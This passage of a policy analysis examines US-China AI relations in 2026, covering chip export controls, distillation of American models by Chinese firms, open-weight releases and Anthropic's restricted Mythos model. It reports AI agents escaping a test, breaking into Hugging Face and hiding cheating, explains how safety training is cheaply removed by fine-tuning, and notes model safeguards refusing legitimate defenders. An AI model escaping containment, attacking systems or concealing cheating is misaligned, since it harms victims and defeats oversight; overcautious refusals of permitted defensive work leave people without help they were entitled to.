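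China responded to the rule on 17 November. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to what the two sides had agreed, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. As reported, neither response threatened the AI dialogue.

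### Who wanted the rule

BIS's announcement describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although chip controls are BIS's job. The wording makes more sense given a dispute within Trump's cabinet.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disagreed about how hard to press China. On 13 November Bessent told CNBC that his department and three others had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List "for months, but Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*). Caputo and Curi, citing six unnamed sources, wrote that Trump approved action against suspected smuggling in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick stalled each time. Lutnick reportedly warned that the curbs would "start a trade war with China". The Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick.

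Most of the anonymous accounts come from Lutnick's opponents, so his case may be stronger than it appears. But Bessent spoke on the record, and the BIS announcement is public. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also favoured wider limits, according to the New York Times report.

Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue, and his department wrote the rule, so he evidently sees no contradiction between safety talks and chip controls. Lutnick wanted to spare China new controls because he was worried about trade. The dispute is therefore not between supporters of safety talks and supporters of chip controls.

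The timing also had more to do with politics in Washington than with the talks. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, presents the rule as a scramble by the Commerce Department to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling. The story adds that Trump often takes punitive action on technology before meeting the Chinese, so the timing may have been partly tactical. Either way, nobody seems to have designed the rule to win a promise on AI safety.

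### Do the controls destroy trust?

Many Chinese officials and scholars argue that a country cannot hold back another's AI industry and also expect frank cooperation on AI risk. Chinese officials complained about access to technology at both Bletchley and the Geneva talks, which is some evidence for this view.

The controls do not appear to be the main obstacle, though, because talks have not consistently stalled after Washington tightened them or recovered after it loosened them. Within a month of the October 2023 rules, China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and agreed to direct talks. In 2025 Washington dropped the worldwide rule and allowed sales of two chip models, but the official dialogue stayed frozen all year. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the November 2026 rule. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to China Money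 Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

These are only a few cases, and other things happened at the same time, including a change of US president and the arrival of Mythos. The cases show that talks can happen despite the controls, but not how much more the two sides might have achieved without them.

China's other means of retaliation help explain why the talks survived. On 3 December 2024, the day after Washington restricted exports of advanced memory chips, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, though it later suspended the ban. During the tariff war of April 2025, it began requiring licences for several rare-earth materials, and the resulting shortages threatened factories in the United States and Europe (Ganglani 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). Between November 2025 and September 2026, American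 imports of the affected materials from China were still about 75% below their earlier level, according to figures from the think tank CSIS quoted by IANS. Cancelling a meeting about AI risk would hurt Washington much less than these restrictions, and China would lose talks it also wants.

Beijing also had a reason to stay on good terms with Trump himself. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that Chinese officials blame the latest curbs on divisions within the administration, and that Trump is "Xi's best option" for preventing more. A Chinese walkout over AI would have strengthened the US officials who wanted tougher controls.

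I think the more serious damage is to candour, especially in the incident channel. Suppose a Chinese company is training a model on rented chips in Malaysia when an AI agent escapes and breaks into an American hospital's computers. To give a useful warning, the company would have to say where the agent was running and on what machines. That would reveal to Washington that a Malaysian data centre was serving a Chinese developer, perhaps without the licence that the new rule requires. The company would lose its computing power, and its supplier could face penalties. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS also makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier such arrangements, so even an old contract might be dangerous to reveal.

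The two governments could reduce this problem without changing any chip rule by agreeing not to use a warning as evidence in an export control case. Similarly, American aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. Such an agreement would be harder to arrange between rivals, because Washington could still use the warning to start an investigation and then find other evidence. But the United States would give up little by making this narrow promise, since without it the company would probably stay silent and Washington would learn nothing about the accident or the chips.

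### Do they give Washington leverage?

Another view is that the controls help safety by making China more willing to compromise. The two arguments for this view need different evidence.

Bill Drexel has suggested that China might favour strict international rules if it could not keep up in AI. The record since Bletchley counts against this, because Chinese models have come much closer to the frontier, yet Xi was still calling for measures against loss of control in 2026. It does not refute Drexel's argument, which concerned strict limits that nobody has offered China.

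The argument also depends on the kind of limit proposed. If American companies could train a model with ten units of compute and Chinese companies with three, a cap of three units per model would lower the American maximum by seven units without affecting China's. A country that is behind should favor such a cap. A freeze on each country's total stock of chips would instead keep the ratio at ten to three permanently, so China would have good reason to refuse it.

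Export controls widen the US lead over China in AI, which makes a cap on frontier AI more attractive to China but gives the United States more to lose by accepting one. Trump has already said that he is reluctant to add guardrails while America is ahead. If the controls work well, they could leave China willing to accept a cap that Washington no longer wants.

The other argument is that the United States could bargain with chips, since China wants better ones. But an offer gives leverage only if China believes it and wants it, and both are in doubt. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule by saying that the most advanced chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). Some members of Congress want to write tighter limits into law, which would make it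 harder for a president to trade them away.

Chinese demand for American chips is also uncertain. After Washington allowed H20 sales in 2025, Chinese officials urged domestic companies to avoid the chip. They want Chinese firms to buy from Chinese makers, such as Huawei, even if their chips perform somewhat worse. As these makers improve, an American offer will be worth less. But Beijing's angry response to a rule on rented computing suggests that American chips still matter a good deal to it, so the offer still has some value in 2026.

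### Can the two be kept apart?

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argue in their Brookings article that the two governments should leave export controls out of the safety talks. In their plan, technical experts would meet regularly and tell each other how they test models for a few specific dangers, and neither side would have to give anything up. They use the word "parallel", borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, to mean that each government would take precautions because it thinks them wise, whether or not the other did the same.

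In the Lima statement, neither president made human control over the use of nuclear weapons conditional on the other's promise, so a dispute about chips gave neither a reason to withdraw. Similarly, if an American tester shares a better way to check whether a model helps with pathogens, China can use it regardless of how many H200 chips it owns.

Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants much tighter controls but reaches a similar conclusion. Brookings quotes him as saying that even an escalation would not "preclude co-operation with China on AI safety". The record since 2023 supports him up to a point, because China has complained about chip controls in the same weeks that it agreed to talk about safety.

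That cooperation, however, required little sacrifice from either country. They have described risks, agreed to hold a dialogue and promised to set up a channel. Chips and safety are easy to separate in these cases because none of these steps affects how much compute anyone has. A mutual limit on development would almost certainly involve compute. If the two governments agreed to cap the size of training runs, Chinese negotiators would immediately, and reasonably, ask whether a country that had accepted the cap still needed to face export controls.

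McGuire wants a dialogue that is "narrowly focused on AI safety issues", but he also hopes for safety agreements that constrain China's AI development. A Chinese official would see export controls openly meant to slow China down, alongside safety agreements likely to have the same effect. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Washington should not use safety discussions to limit the abilities of Chinese models, and their own plan avoids this problem by asking for less.

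Chips will stay out of safety talks only if both governments keep them out. The United States can remove chips from its agenda, but it cannot stop the Chinese delegation from raising them, as happened in Geneva. Separating the subjects is even harder because Bessent and He Lifeng handle trade and AI together. The best practical safeguard is probably a separate meeting on chips, where Chinese negotiators can raise complaints about the H200, leaving the engineers free to compare tests in the safety talks.

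### Trading chips for safety

MacCarthy and Schonander reject the most direct way of linking chip controls to safety talks, a deal in which the United States would allow China more powerful chips and China would restrict its open-weight models in return. They call this a "transactional quid pro quo" that Washington should not even contemplate. Scott Singer and Christina Knight, whom they cite, likewise want the talks to cover a shared understanding of risk and ways to reduce it, neither of which requires a trade.

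There are good reasons to be wary of trading chips for safety promises. China could abandon its promise after the chips were delivered, and the United States could not take them back. The chips would also help China train the kind of model that the promise was supposed to make safe. And a government that expects something in return for safety measures has a reason to hold back those it would have taken anyway. China has its own interest in keeping its models from helping terrorists, so Washington might end up giving up chips for safeguards that China would have adopted without them.

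The best argument for easing chip controls in exchange for safety commitments is that China has wanted the controls eased since 2023. Limiting AI development would be a real sacrifice for Beijing, and appeals to a common interest have so far produced only general statements. Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union involved hard bargaining, and neither side expected the other to give up weapons out of goodwill. If China ever accepts outside testing of its strongest models, it will probably want something in return.

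Renting Chinese companies access to chips in exchange for safety commitments would be a better trade than selling them the chips. The November rule, although meant to restrict large-scale computing services to Chinese companies, has created a licence for them. BIS could in principle grant the licence on condition that the customer tests its model for help with biological weapons before releasing it, and reports serious incidents. If the customer broke these conditions, the data centre could cut off its access the same day, which answers the objection that chips can't be recovered once delivered.

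Renting chips to Chinese companies that pass a safety test would still help a rival build stronger models, and a company could change its model after passing. China might also refuse, because its companies would depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off, and an American licence would in effect regulate Chinese AI. A small trial with one or two companies would at least show whether Beijing was interested, but it would have to get past Congress, where Moolenaar and others treat any access as a loophole.

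The United States has already made large concessions on chips, and there is no public sign that it asked for safety commitments in return. The government negotiated a 15% share of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales and took a 25% tariff on the H200. The conditions for H200 licences covered supplies to American customers, security and military use, but did not require Chinese buyers to test their models. In the trade truce of late 2025, the two sides suspended some of their export controls, and Trump lowered tariffs in exchange for Chinese action on fentanyl ingredients, soybean purchases and a pause in the rare-earth controls, according to Ganglani, who does not list AI safety among the terms.

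The agreement to start a dialogue came five months after the H200 decision, which may have improved the mood. But Bessent attributed the dialogue to Mythos, and the promise to exchange views was so modest that China hardly needed a concession to make it. Washington never proposed trading chips for safety commitments, so these concessions don't show that such a trade would fail. Washington sold access to the chips for money and trade terms, and it now has less to offer in a safety deal.

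## Disputes over models: copying, open release and access

In 2026 the United States and China clashed over finished AI models as well as chips. American developers accused Chinese companies of copying their models, two committee chairmen in Congress attacked the spread of cheap Chinese models, and a defensive programme built on the strongest American model excluded every Chinese institution. All three disputes affect frontier risk, because a dangerous ability can spread from one model to another without its safeguards.

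### How one model's answers train another

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission.

The copier sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers and trains its own weaker model to produce similar ones. Answers that spell out the reasoning are especially useful because the weaker model can learn from them how to reach a result. The copier can also have the stronger model grade the weaker model's work and use the grades as rewards in further training. Neither method requires breaking into a server or stealing the stronger model's weights.

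Taipei Times (2026) reported that on 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. According to The News International, OpenAI wrote that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had accessed its models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs.

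Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave a much more detailed account. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China, but it traced more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts were after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
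| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounts for about 1% of the exchanges. That share could still matter, because DeepSeek taught smaller models to reason with about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model. MiniMax's collection was far larger, and Anthropic noticed it before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

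The companies bought access from resellers, which run large networks of fake accounts and replace any that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those of ordinary customers.

Outsiders cannot check the internet addresses and request data behind these findings. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the findings to argue for chip controls, which it has long supported. But Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in April that all the major American developers had made similar accusations. In a November report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen of two House committees wrote that federal investigations had found Chinese developers using false accounts in the same way.

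It is far less clear how much of China's progress is due to the copying. Anthropic says the progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and an analysis in Just Security concludes that China's apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone. The figures show that the companies collected a lot of material, but they don't measure how much worse the companies' models would be without it.

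The Chinese side has said little in reply. DeepSeek and its parent company did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers of their *Nature* paper that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, though its training data included web pages that may have contained AI-written text. Their denial covered only R1 and OpenAI, and it came before the accusations of 2026.

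### Why safeguards may not carry over

A developer protects a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, running separate programs called classifiers that block harmful conversations, and monitoring customers for patterns of abuse. A copy trained only on the model's answers to coding questions has few refusals to learn from, and it does not include the developer's classifiers or monitoring.

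Copying a model probably transfers its dangerous abilities in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the Mythos model's skill at breaking into software to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which is what the three Chinese companies were trying to copy. The risk for biological weapons is less clear, because training on answers about code gives a model no knowledge of pathogens.

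Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, went further than Anthropic in an April memo, writing that distillation lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. But a company need not remove safeguards deliberately, because a distilled model lacks them unless the company adds its own. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write inoffensive alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects. A company that can train a model this way can also train it to refuse requests about weapons.

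The accusations also make joint testing harder. To detect copying, Anthropic looks for thousands of similar prompts, spread over many accounts and aimed at one narrow ability. A safety tester checking whether a model helps with cyberattacks sends much the same prompts. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on university and security-research accounts, which copiers had often exploited. A Chinese laboratory that only wanted to measure Claude's risks would find it hard to get an account, and even harder to prove that it was not collecting training data. This is another reason for each side to test only its own models and compare methods.

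Beijing may come to care more about copying as its own companies have more to lose. In July 2026, Chinese officials discussed treating the theft of proprietary AI technology as a national security offence, according to the Reuters exclusive *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (Potkin, 2026). Such a law would protect Chinese secrets but would give American developers no remedy.

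### Why companies publish their weights

Most Chinese developers release open-weight models. Brookings describes open release as a way to embed the models in technology at home and abroad. The House chairmen quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who wrote of combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning that customers would find it hard to leave. Open release also suits a company short of chips, because customers run the model on their own machines. Quartz (2026) reported that in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI.

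Many other countries gain from the policy of open release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. Elsewhere, a small downloaded model may be the only one that a ministry or university can run without sending its data abroad.

The only safeguard that comes with a downloaded model is its training to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can remove that with further training. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment by Qi and colleagues, who undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than $0.20. The House chairmen say that removing the safeguards from the newest model by Z.ai, which they call Zhipu, would cost a few thousand dollars.

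Qi and colleagues spent their $0.20 on a closed model, using a service that lets customers fine-tune it. Gomes concludes that restricting open-weight models would leave much of the problem unsolved. But a company that offers such a service can at least inspect customers' training data and close their accounts.

Gomes's main argument is stronger. It holds that if a government restricts open-weight models without offering an alternative, users will turn to foreign providers, smuggled chips and other unsupervised sources. This is a good reason for the United States not to act alone, because its users could download a Chinese model. It is a weaker objection to both countries withholding the same few dangerous models, because users would then have no comparable model to switch to.

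### The American objection to Chinese open models

The US government does not object to open release in itself. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said open models have "geostrategic value". A bill advancing in Congress in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

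The Republican House chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their findings on 20 November after a seven-month investigation. They obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that American companies choose Chinese models because the models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones. The chairmen fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, whose equipment American carriers bought because it was affordable. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese maker.

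Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen made twelve recommendations, including that the government bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, have suppliers list the models inside their products, and support an American open-weight programme. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) adds that the investigation looked at whether companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

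These recommendations mostly address dependence on China. If Airbnb replaced a Chinese open-weight model with an American one, it would depend less on a Chinese supplier, but a criminal could still download either model. An American open-weight model as strong as Z.ai's would be a new source of frontier risk.

The chairmen do have serious evidence of that risk. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete cyberattacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous to release. A few weeks later, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model.

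### China considers limits of its own

By July, Chinese officials were also having doubts about open release. Potkin reported that the commerce ministry had spent a month talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models. The limits could apply to both closed and more open models, including some that the companies had not yet released. Potkin's sources did not know whether or when any limits would take effect.

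Limits might resemble those proposed by a roundtable of Chinese legal experts in May. Developers would file a simple notice for basic open-source tools and undergo a security review for more advanced ones. They would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models from public release or restrict them to use within China. Restricting a model to China would be hard unless the developer kept its weights private, because anyone in the country who had the weights could send them abroad.

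China had evidently not closed its leading models by early December, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was still available to download. If China closes them later, it will probably do so to protect a national asset, but fewer criminals would then get hold of strong models. The United States could welcome such a decision without having negotiated for it, provided it did not then release an equally dangerous model itself.

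Brookings opposes using safety talks to press China to give up open release. It suggests that the two countries instead work together on making safeguards survive in open-weight models, an unsolved technical problem that affects both. This joint research would reveal little about either side's strongest models. If it failed, the only safe course would be not to publish the most dangerous models.

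### Mythos and the programme without China

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. In a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws that software makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, Mythos combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

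Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could fix their software first. This programme, Project Glasswing, expanded in June to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

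China's largest banks and telephone companies would meet that standard, but no Chinese institution took part, as Brookings noted. Anthropic had written at the launch that the new cyber abilities were another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead". China still received some protection because the fixes to Linux and other common software are available to everyone, but programs that only Chinese organisations use did not get the same checks.

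A representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access to its Mythos model at a closed-door meeting hosted by the Carnegie Endowment in Singapore. Anthropic refused. The request alarmed White House security officials, and American officials said Beijing had almost certainly approved it, according to a New York Times report that Telecomlive relayed in *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

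China had good defensive reasons to ask. Potkin's sources said the authorities feared that Washington would use Mythos against Chinese interests. But a model that can find a flaw for its owner to fix can also find it for an attacker, and Anthropic could not have controlled how a Chinese agency used the results.

Americans could instead tell Chinese software makers about the flaws without handing over the model. This would extend the usual practice of reporting a flaw privately to whoever can fix it. But a Chinese rule from 2021 requires suppliers to report new flaws to the industry ministry within two days. If the same software were also used outside China, Beijing might learn of a flaw before everyone had fixed it.

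The exclusion did not discourage Chinese developers. DeepSeek, which had never taken outside money, raised $7.4 billion after Mythos appeared. Yang, Liu and Osawa attributed the decision to raise money to Mythos, citing three people familiar with the thinking of DeepSeek's chief executive. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said China needed its own Mythos.

### The order of 12 June

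On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order came in a letter from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not immediately check its customers' nationalities, so it shut both models down for everyone.

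Accounts conflict on why the US government ordered access to Fable 5 suspended. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's letter gave no details, but that officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The Washington Examiner instead linked the order to a hacking incident involving China. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but its later account is much more specific. According to that account, Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them.

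Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same code. If so, a Chinese developer could already give foreigners whatever the order denied them.

The US government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day with an improved classifier. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic and officials discussed wider access. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI faced a similar request to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access, which include a newer Mythos model.

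The order probably affected America's allies more than China, where Anthropic did not sell its models. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, and a ban on all foreign nationals covers British testers too. If the US government can cut off an ally's testers without warning, China has little reason to expect dependable access under any agreement. Access for Chinese institutions is also "politically radioactive" in Washington, according to Paul Triolo, quoted by Brookings.

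### Does a narrower gap help cooperation?

A large American lead might help because China could take safety talks more seriously when it feels behind, as it seems to have done at the time of Bletchley. The lead would also give American developers time to be careful. A company two years ahead could spend six months on extra testing and still lead by eighteen months. If it were only three months ahead, roughly the gap Raschka calculated, the same delay would leave it three months behind.

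The opposite view is that similar capabilities create similar fears. If a country's companies can build a model capable of hacking into banks, its government has to worry about criminals stealing the model and about accidents during tests. The government also has something useful to offer in return for the other side's warnings and test methods.

The revival of talks in May 2026 fits both views. Mythos showed that the United States was ahead and frightened officials in Beijing. It also frightened officials in Washington, partly because they could expect others to catch up. Anthropic predicted in June that many companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, and by September Z.ai's model had caught up on at least one important skill.

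Earlier events fit neither view well. The American lead was larger in 2024, but the Geneva talks that year achieved little. DeepSeek's R1 narrowed the gap in January 2025, and official talks did not resume that year. The size of the gap appears to matter less than whether leaders are alarmed and have an occasion to meet.

A narrower gap should therefore make it easier to exchange warnings and testing methods. Triolo expected the first official talks to try to agree on what counts as a frontier model. If the definition is based on what a model can do, it will cover the strongest Chinese models as well as American ones, so Chinese officials will be discussing rules for their own industry.

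Limits on development are a harder case. When the gap is small, neither country can safely slow down alone, so both would gain more from an agreement to slow down together. Each would also gain more from cheating, because a few months of secret training could reverse a three-month lead but would barely reduce a two-year one. The two countries would therefore need much better verification than with a wide gap.

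Defenders lose most when the gap between the release of a restricted model and a comparable open one is short. Organisations with access to Mythos had about five months to find and fix flaws before a model with similar skill at building attacks was free to download. If the next gap is shorter, defenders will have to fix their systems faster, including hospitals and small banks that have never had access to a restricted model.

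The gap could also widen again. If Chinese progress depends heavily on distillation, American companies could slow it by blocking the false accounts, and Washington might then see less need to bargain. But if Chinese developers can manage without American outputs, blocking the accounts will make little difference, and waiting for a stronger bargaining position would waste time both governments could use to prepare for accidents.

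## Companies as participants in AI diplomacy

A handful of companies build the strongest models, test them first and employ many of the people who can interpret the results, so governments negotiating about frontier risk need facts that only these companies have. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models for download. Hugging Face's timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the victim had been a Chinese hospital, American officials would have had to learn from OpenAI what the agents were doing and how to stop them before warning Beijing. Governments can use the incident channel to share only what their companies have told them.

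Companies get early notice of what governments plan, a say in rules that will bind them, and publicity. A careful company also gains from a common rule because careless rivals can no longer undercut it.

Companies take part in AI diplomacy as advisers, signatories and lobbyists. As advisers they supply facts, as they did when they reviewed the draft of the International AI Safety Report. As signatories they make promises, as some did in Seoul. As lobbyists they ask for rules that would improve their position in the market. A chief executive may do all three in the same speech. Governments should check whether the facts are true, whether companies keep their promises, and who would gain from the proposed rules.

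### Musk's case for inviting China

Elon Musk attended the 2023 Bletchley summit as the head of xAI, an AI company he had announced less than four months earlier. He told Rishi Sunak on stage in London after the summit that the meeting would have been pointless without China. Musk had visited China earlier that year, had talked with its leaders mainly about AI safety, and thought they took it seriously. Sunak told him that anyone who wanted a "serious conversation" had to invite China, Henshall reported.

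Musk also runs Tesla, which made about half of its cars in Shanghai, so he had good reason to speak well of Chinese leaders. The factory probably helped him get meetings that few AI researchers could. His audience had only his word for what the leaders thought. But a former adviser who did not share Musk's business interest in Shanghai recalled that Wang Yi had told a British delegation that August that AI could "kill us all". That makes Musk's account more believable. The account was still only an argument for inviting China, and it did not show what China would agree to once it came.

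### The Security Council session of September 2026

France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold a ministerial meeting on 23 September 2026, the day Xi Jinping arrived in Washington. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it gives more people access to dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise. Yoshua Bengio spoke, as did the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), OpenAI (Sam Altman) and Hugging Face (Clément Delangue).

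According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Amodei proposed that governments begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system.

The ban is an easy first step because the United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has outlawed such weapons since 1975, however they are made, so neither would give up anything it may lawfully do. Verification is much harder because the convention has no inspectors and its members have never agreed on a way to check compliance. To verify a ban on AI-made weapons, someone would have to test whether a model helps with pathogens and confirm that the developer had not kept a less restricted version.

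Washington has already shown some interest in verification. In September 2025, Trump promised the UN that he would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an "AI verification system", according to the Carnegie Endowment. He apparently meant using AI to check compliance with the treaty, whereas Amodei wants governments to check on AI. American diplomats could still cite the promise if they wanted to take up Amodei's proposal.

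Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence at the Pentagon under Obama, gives a reason to doubt the whole sequence. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes his claim that Russia, China and North Korea still develop prohibited biological weapons. He concludes that America must deny their researchers access to the most capable models. China denies having such weapons. If Weber is right, China is already breaking its promise not to develop them, so a second promise would be worth little, and letting Chinese inspectors test American models would be dangerous. A ban could still help against terrorists if each government tested its own companies' models and required safeguards. That agreement would be weaker than the one Amodei described, because each side would have to trust the other's testers.

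Governments can agree on an alert system without having a way to verify its warnings, as the United States and China did with their incident channel two days after Amodei spoke.

Altman asked for international standards and "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He wanted secure channels for companies as well as governments. A channel between companies could be faster, since one company's engineer could tell another's which agent to block without going through two foreign ministries. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that competing countries have come together before over a powerful new technology.

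Altman's speech cannot have prompted the American offer of a channel, because Scott Bessent had raised the idea with the Chinese three days earlier. OpenAI may have argued for one in private. On the day Altman spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, so OpenAI would be among the first companies with an incident to report.

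Delangue described the July attack on Hugging Face from the victim's side. When his team tried to use closed American models to defend the company, the models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open-weight Chinese model instead. This failure was predictable, because a defender who asks a model what malicious code does looks much like an attacker who wants to improve it. Delangue told the Council that control of AI by a few companies and countries was a bigger risk than powerful AI itself.

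The episode shows a drawback of strict safeguards, and of proposals to keep Chinese models out of sensitive American systems. But it is one case, and attackers can download the same models. Developers could partly solve the problem by vetting defenders in advance, as Anthropic now does, though this doesn't help an organisation that first needs access during an attack.

On 12 September, Amodei called on companies to improve their models more slowly. *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk supported the call and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who was not part of the session, opposed it. Opponents of a slowdown can argue that companies already have an incentive to build safe models. This is a fair point about harm to customers, since few people would keep paying for an agent that deleted their files. The argument is much weaker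 for a pathogen made with a model's help, because most of its victims would never have bought the model.

All four executives had money at stake.

| Speaker | Position | How his company could gain | What could test the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | A ban, verification and alerts | It sells closed models and can afford extensive testing | Whether outside testers find the same dangerous abilities |
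| Altman, OpenAI | Shared incident reporting | Rivals would have to disclose their failures too | Whether early warnings have limited the damage in past incidents |
| Delangue, Hugging Face | Open models and less concentrated control | Its business depends on people sharing open models | Whether other defenders met the same refusals |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | No coordinated slowdown | A slower pace could make it harder to overtake the leading developers | Whether companies delay risky models without outside pressure |

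Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the rules that Amodei and Altman propose. Governments should take this into account when they write the rules, perhaps by exempting small developers or paying for their tests. But the advantage to these companies does not show that the tests are unnecessary, and inspectors with no financial stake can assess whether they are needed.

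Bengio acknowledged that many people dismiss the companies' warnings as a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed that agents escaped containment, attacked other systems and changed their answers to hide cheating. The claim that the danger is real therefore doesn't rest on the companies' word. Their proposed remedies deserve more suspicion, because companies tend to recommend measures they can accept. Bengio wanted governments to license frontier AI, which would demand more of companies than incident reporting because governments could refuse permission.

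The two companies' promises to slow down were also hard to check. Amodei told the Council that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*), and Altman said OpenAI had slowed down unilaterally before and would again. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace. Those models must have been in preparation for months, so the releases don't prove the calls were insincere. But a company that wants credit for slowing down has to say what it delayed and for how long.

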